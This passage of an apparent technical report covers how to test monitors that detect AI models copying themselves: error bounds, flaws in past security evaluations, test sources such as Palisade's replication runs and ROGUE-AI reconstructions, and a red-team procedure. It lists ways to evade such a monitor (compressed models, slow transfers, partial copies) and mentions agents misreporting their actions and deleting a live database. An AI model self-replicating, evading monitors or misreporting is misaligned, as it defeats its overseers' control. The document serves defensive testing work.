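At the rate in the last row, half of the hypothetical provider's alarms would be real. To demonstrate that rate, the provider would have to run the monitor for more than three years without a false alarm. In that time it would almost certainly update the monitor, and its customers would change what they run, so the early data would be weak evidence of how the current version performs.

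Testing the monitor in two stages takes just as long. Suppose the first stage flags 1 in 10,000 harmless jobs, and the second must wrongly confirm fewer than 1 in 40,000 of those. Showing that it does takes 120,000 false alarms from the first stage, which at 100 a day take the same 1,200 days to accumulate. Ten providers of this size running the same version could finish in four months by pooling their data, and they would need to share only their counts of jobs and false alarms.

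A test that allows no errors can also fail a good monitor. A monitor with a true false-positive rate of 1 in a million has only a 5% chance of checking three million jobs without a false alarm. A monitor would need a rate of about 1 in 28 million to pass nine times in ten. A longer test that allows a few errors is fairer to the vendor and gives the buyer a better estimate of the rate.

All these numbers assume independent trials. Three million jobs from one customer who runs the same program every few seconds are closer to one trial than to three million. Similarly, detecting 60 copies made by the same script on the same network mostly shows that the monitor detects that script.

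### Mistakes in earlier tests

DARPA's 1998 and 1999 evaluations of intrusion detection systems show that a large test can still mislead. For privacy reasons, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory generated artificial traffic meant to resemble that of an Air Force base. McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that the laboratory had published no evidence that this traffic would cause as many false alarms as real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of strange but harmless data, such as sudden floods of packets from badly written software, and the artificial traffic apparently left it out. The measured false-alarm rates may therefore have been poor predictors of what an operator would see.

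The attacks were unrepresentative too. The laboratory used between 34 and 114 attacks of each of four kinds, although simple probes were by far the most common kind on real networks. Apart from probes, nearly all the test attacks hit the same few machines, so a team could have cut its false alarms by ignoring the other machines. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this, but developers evaluated their own detectors and adapted the data to suit them, which could have biased the results without any dishonesty.

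Similar errors were still common twenty years later. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers on machine learning from the four leading security conferences for ten kinds of error, and found at least three of them in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data did not properly represent the real problem. In 73%, the researchers had used information that a detector would not have in practice, such as data from the future. In more than half, the researchers tested only in the laboratory, and in more than half they gave too little thought to attackers who adapt to the detector. These counts include papers in which the error was only partly present. The papers discussed the error in only 22% of cases.

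In one of their experiments, they trained a detector on harmless Android apps from Google's store and malware from Chinese stores, and it caught 96% of the malware. It caught only 85% when both the harmless apps and the malware came from Google's store. The detector had partly learned to recognise the store, and the web address of Google's store was one of its five strongest signs that an app was harmless. A replication monitor could learn a similar shortcut if every planted copy ran on a test account and every harmless job ran on a customer account.

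In another experiment, Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, a detector built from neural networks, with a rule that only counted packets. The test data was a recording of the Mirai botnet infecting a small network. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune detected 88% of the malicious packets and the simple rule detected 99.6%. The rule probably wouldn't work well on a real network, where an attack would be a tiny part of the traffic. The recorded attack was too conspicuous for the test to separate good detectors from bad ones. Testers of a replication monitor should also try a simple rule, such as flagging every transfer of more than 50 gigabytes to a new machine. If the rule does as well as the monitor, either the test is too easy or the monitor isn't worth buying.

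### Independent tests of security products

Antivirus laboratories test products on harmless software as well as malware, because a product that blocked everything would detect every virus. SE Labs' *Testing Methodology* (2022) says a product should let people use the computer normally and install new applications with little or no difficulty. Before the test, the laboratory also decides how it will rate each product, and it doesn't change this afterwards. Headline results are often much less informative. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reported that 11 of 14 products passed, but a buyer can't work out a product's false-positive rate from a pass.

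MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, imitates known attackers on a test network and publishes how each vendor's product responds. In early rounds, some products raised thousands of alerts in one scenario, which made it easy to detect nearly everything. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE responded by adding harmless background activity, tracking false positives and publishing the number of alerts.

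The 2024 round included 20 harmless activities in the detection tests and 30 in the protection tests, according to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*. William Booth, who managed the evaluations for MITRE, said that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. Ignoring all 20 harmless activities shows only that a product's false-positive rate is below about 15%, and ignoring all 30 shows only that it is below about 10%. At 10%, the hypothetical provider would have 100,000 false alarms a day.

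In its 2025 round, MITRE (2025) imitated a criminal group and a Chinese espionage group, and put more weight on alerts that give analysts useful context. One protection test contained only harmless activity, and Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. Cybereason still advertised "100% accuracy with zero false positives", though it may have been referring only to the detection tests. CrowdStrike (2025) also claimed zero false positives, along with 100% detection and 100% protection.

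Cybereason also detected all 90 attack steps, but these came from only two staged attacks. A product that recognises one step of an attack will often recognise the next, so the result doesn't show that its miss rate is below about 3%, as 90 detections in independent trials would.

MITRE dropped another 2025 test, in which an attacker changed which login systems a network trusted, because the attack was hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. A test of replication monitors would have this problem throughout, since copying a model is normal work. The testers have to write down before each run who may copy what, and to which machine. Otherwise they will be arguing after each alarm about whether it was correct.

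Participation in MITRE's evaluation fell from 19 vendors in 2024 to 11 in 2025, and Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks were among those that did not take part. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have since joined a new programme run by SE Labs. Nobody seems to run a comparable public test for detecting replication, so a provider will have to organise its own.

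### Where test cases can come from

The most direct source is Palisade's experiment. Air and colleagues published their test set-up and records of their agents' runs, which include at least 94 completed copies, though most come from a few similar targets. A tester can rerun the set-up on monitored machines to get the traffic and billing records that a monitor needs. Air and colleagues put the price of a suitable GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, so two machines would cost $2 to $4 for an hour. About 27% of the runs with Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy, counting refusals as failures. Each copy would therefore cost roughly $7 to $15, and 60 would cost less than $1,000. Staff time to build a safe network for the test would probably cost far more.

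Test cases can also come from real incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds reported incidents involving AI agents. ("Replication" here means recreating an incident, not a model copying itself.) Its AI agents search for reports, compare each one with the most detailed source available and identify the reported cause. Of 253 reports, 76 needed correcting and two contradicted their sources, so building test cases from news stories alone would be risky.

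Another agent then builds an offline version of the incident and a matched control, which is the same except that it lacks the blamed cause. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In the rebuilt incident, the agent's software tests use the live database, and in the control they use a temporary one. A program inspects the final state of the files and records to decide whether harm occurred, because agents often misreport what they did. For a model *M*, the effect of the blamed cause is the difference between two probabilities of harm:

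$$\tau_M = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{cause present}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{cause removed})$$

Wang and colleagues built 108 reconstructions of 96 incidents and reproduced the reported harm in 89% of them, in some cases only with older or weaker models. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs that included the cause blamed for the incident, and in at most 1% of control runs. Each reconstruction cost $3.28 on average, including trials with all five models. Running the whole collection on another model costs between $0.54 and $47.

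ROGUE-AI tests agents and would need changes before it could test a monitor. Many of its services are simulations that produce no realistic network traffic. It also rebuilt only the first stage of the Hugging Face incident, the agents' use of a message board, because an offline test could not reproduce the weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. Its low prices are therefore a poor guide to the cost of test cases with real GPUs and large transfers.

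The matched control is the part most worth borrowing. For each planted replication, a tester can have an engineer make an authorised copy of the same model on the same equipment. Suppose a monitor flags 57 of 60 planted copies. If it flags only three of the 60 authorised copies, it can distinguish the two. If it flags 55, it is detecting large transfers, or perhaps the test network itself, and its 95% detection rate is very weak evidence that it can detect self-replication.

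Published cases are also a weaker test when a language model does the triage, because it may have seen them in training. Three models given the openings of the 108 reconstructions named the right incident for only 12, so the problem was small for that set. A tester can reduce it further by keeping some cases unpublished.

### A test procedure for a replication monitor

The provider should settle the monitor's version, its threshold and what counts as one event before testing begins. If the designers see the results and then change the threshold or add exceptions to remove particular false alarms, they need new data to test the changed monitor.

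Testers should measure the false-positive rate on the provider's own records. They can replay a month of these through the monitor, choosing a month later than any the designers used. They should keep cases with uncertain labels, which Arp and colleagues warn against removing from a test. Staff then investigate the alarms, since one of them could be a real replication. Testers should report benign triggers separately but still count them towards the workload.

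Planted copies need an isolated network with no route to the internet, login details that work nowhere else and a person who can cut the power. The agents in OpenAI's test reached the internet through a server that supplied software, so the network shouldn't share even routine services with the rest of the company. If the monitor checks only volume and destination, a script that sends a file of random data can replace the AI agent and its weights. This is safer, but a script won't improvise, so some of the copies should come from real agents. The testers can then mix the records of these copies into a day of ordinary ones, using account names and account ages that don't reveal which copies were planted.

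Someone other than the monitor's designers should choose the variants, and the designers should see only some of them before the test. The hidden ones might include a compressed model, a download from a public site, a transfer spread over a month, and an agent that copies only its text files. Kaya and colleagues found that the performance of malware detectors fell from about 95% to 17% outside the laboratory, which is a reason to make the hidden variants very different from the familiar ones. Once the designers have studied a hidden variant, the testers have to replace it.

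The results for each variant need their own error bounds. If a monitor catches all ten copies of each of six variants, the test puts its average miss rate for that mix below about 5%, but its miss rate for any one variant could still be as high as 26%. Showing a rate below 5% for every variant would take 360 copies, 60 of each.

A red team, acting as the attacker, should then try to evade the monitor with full knowledge of how it works. ROGUE-AI gives some idea of how much deliberate evasion can change the result. When agents worked under checks such as lists of permitted actions, the five models caused harm in 26 of 730 runs, or about 4%. In variants designed to get around the same checks, they caused harm in 98 of 352 runs, or 28%. The useful results from the red team are which methods worked and how long they took to find. Its success rate is not an estimate of how often real copies would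 escape, because its members choose the methods most likely to work.

AI models can be part of the red team. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network that the AI Security Institute had hardened and had not planted with a route for an attacker. Testers could use such models to find ways past a monitor that its designers hadn't considered, as long as the test network is well isolated.

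The red team should test the staff as well as the software. American government red teams recently broke into two organisations that run critical infrastructure, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two cases can't establish a detection rate, but the other organisation learned that its security team could miss an intrusion, which it could not have learned from its vendor's figures.

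Finally, the monitor should run on live traffic for perhaps 90 days without triggering any automatic response. This trial shows how many alarms it raises on ordinary days and on the busiest day, and whether the rate rises as customers change what they run. At a million jobs a day, 90 days without a false alarm would put the false-positive rate below about 1 in 30 million. If the monitor instead raised 100 false alarms a day, the provider would have 9,000 examples to help it learn what causes them. Someone should still review the most serious alarms each day, because a real copy could appear during the trial.

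Testers will learn almost nothing about the detection rate from running the monitor silently, because there will probably be no real cases. They can plant records of self-copying in the live stream without telling the analysts, and measure how long someone takes to recognise each copy and decide what to do. The provider should repeat at least these planted tests after every major update.

### Figures to ask for

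A buyer or regulator should ask for counts instead of percentages. "Zero false positives" could mean none in 30 trials or none in 30 million, and anyone who has the counts can calculate the bound. The most useful figures are:

- the number of harmless events tested, what counts as one event, and how many raised an alarm
- the same counts for large transfers alone, and the number of alarms on the busiest day
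- the number of planted copies of each variant, how many the monitor detected, and which variants its designers had seen
- the number of authorised copies in the matched controls that raised an alarm
- the time from the start of each planted transfer to the alarm, and from the alarm to a decision by staff
- what the red team knew, how long it worked and which methods got past the monitor
- the share of usable machines that the monitor covers, and for what size of model
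- the version tested, the dates of the test and every change since

If a vendor's monitor detected 57 of 60 planted copies, the best estimate of its miss rate is 5%, but the buyer can rule out only rates above about 12% with 95% confidence. When the buyer compares two products, a difference of three or four detected copies could easily be due to chance.
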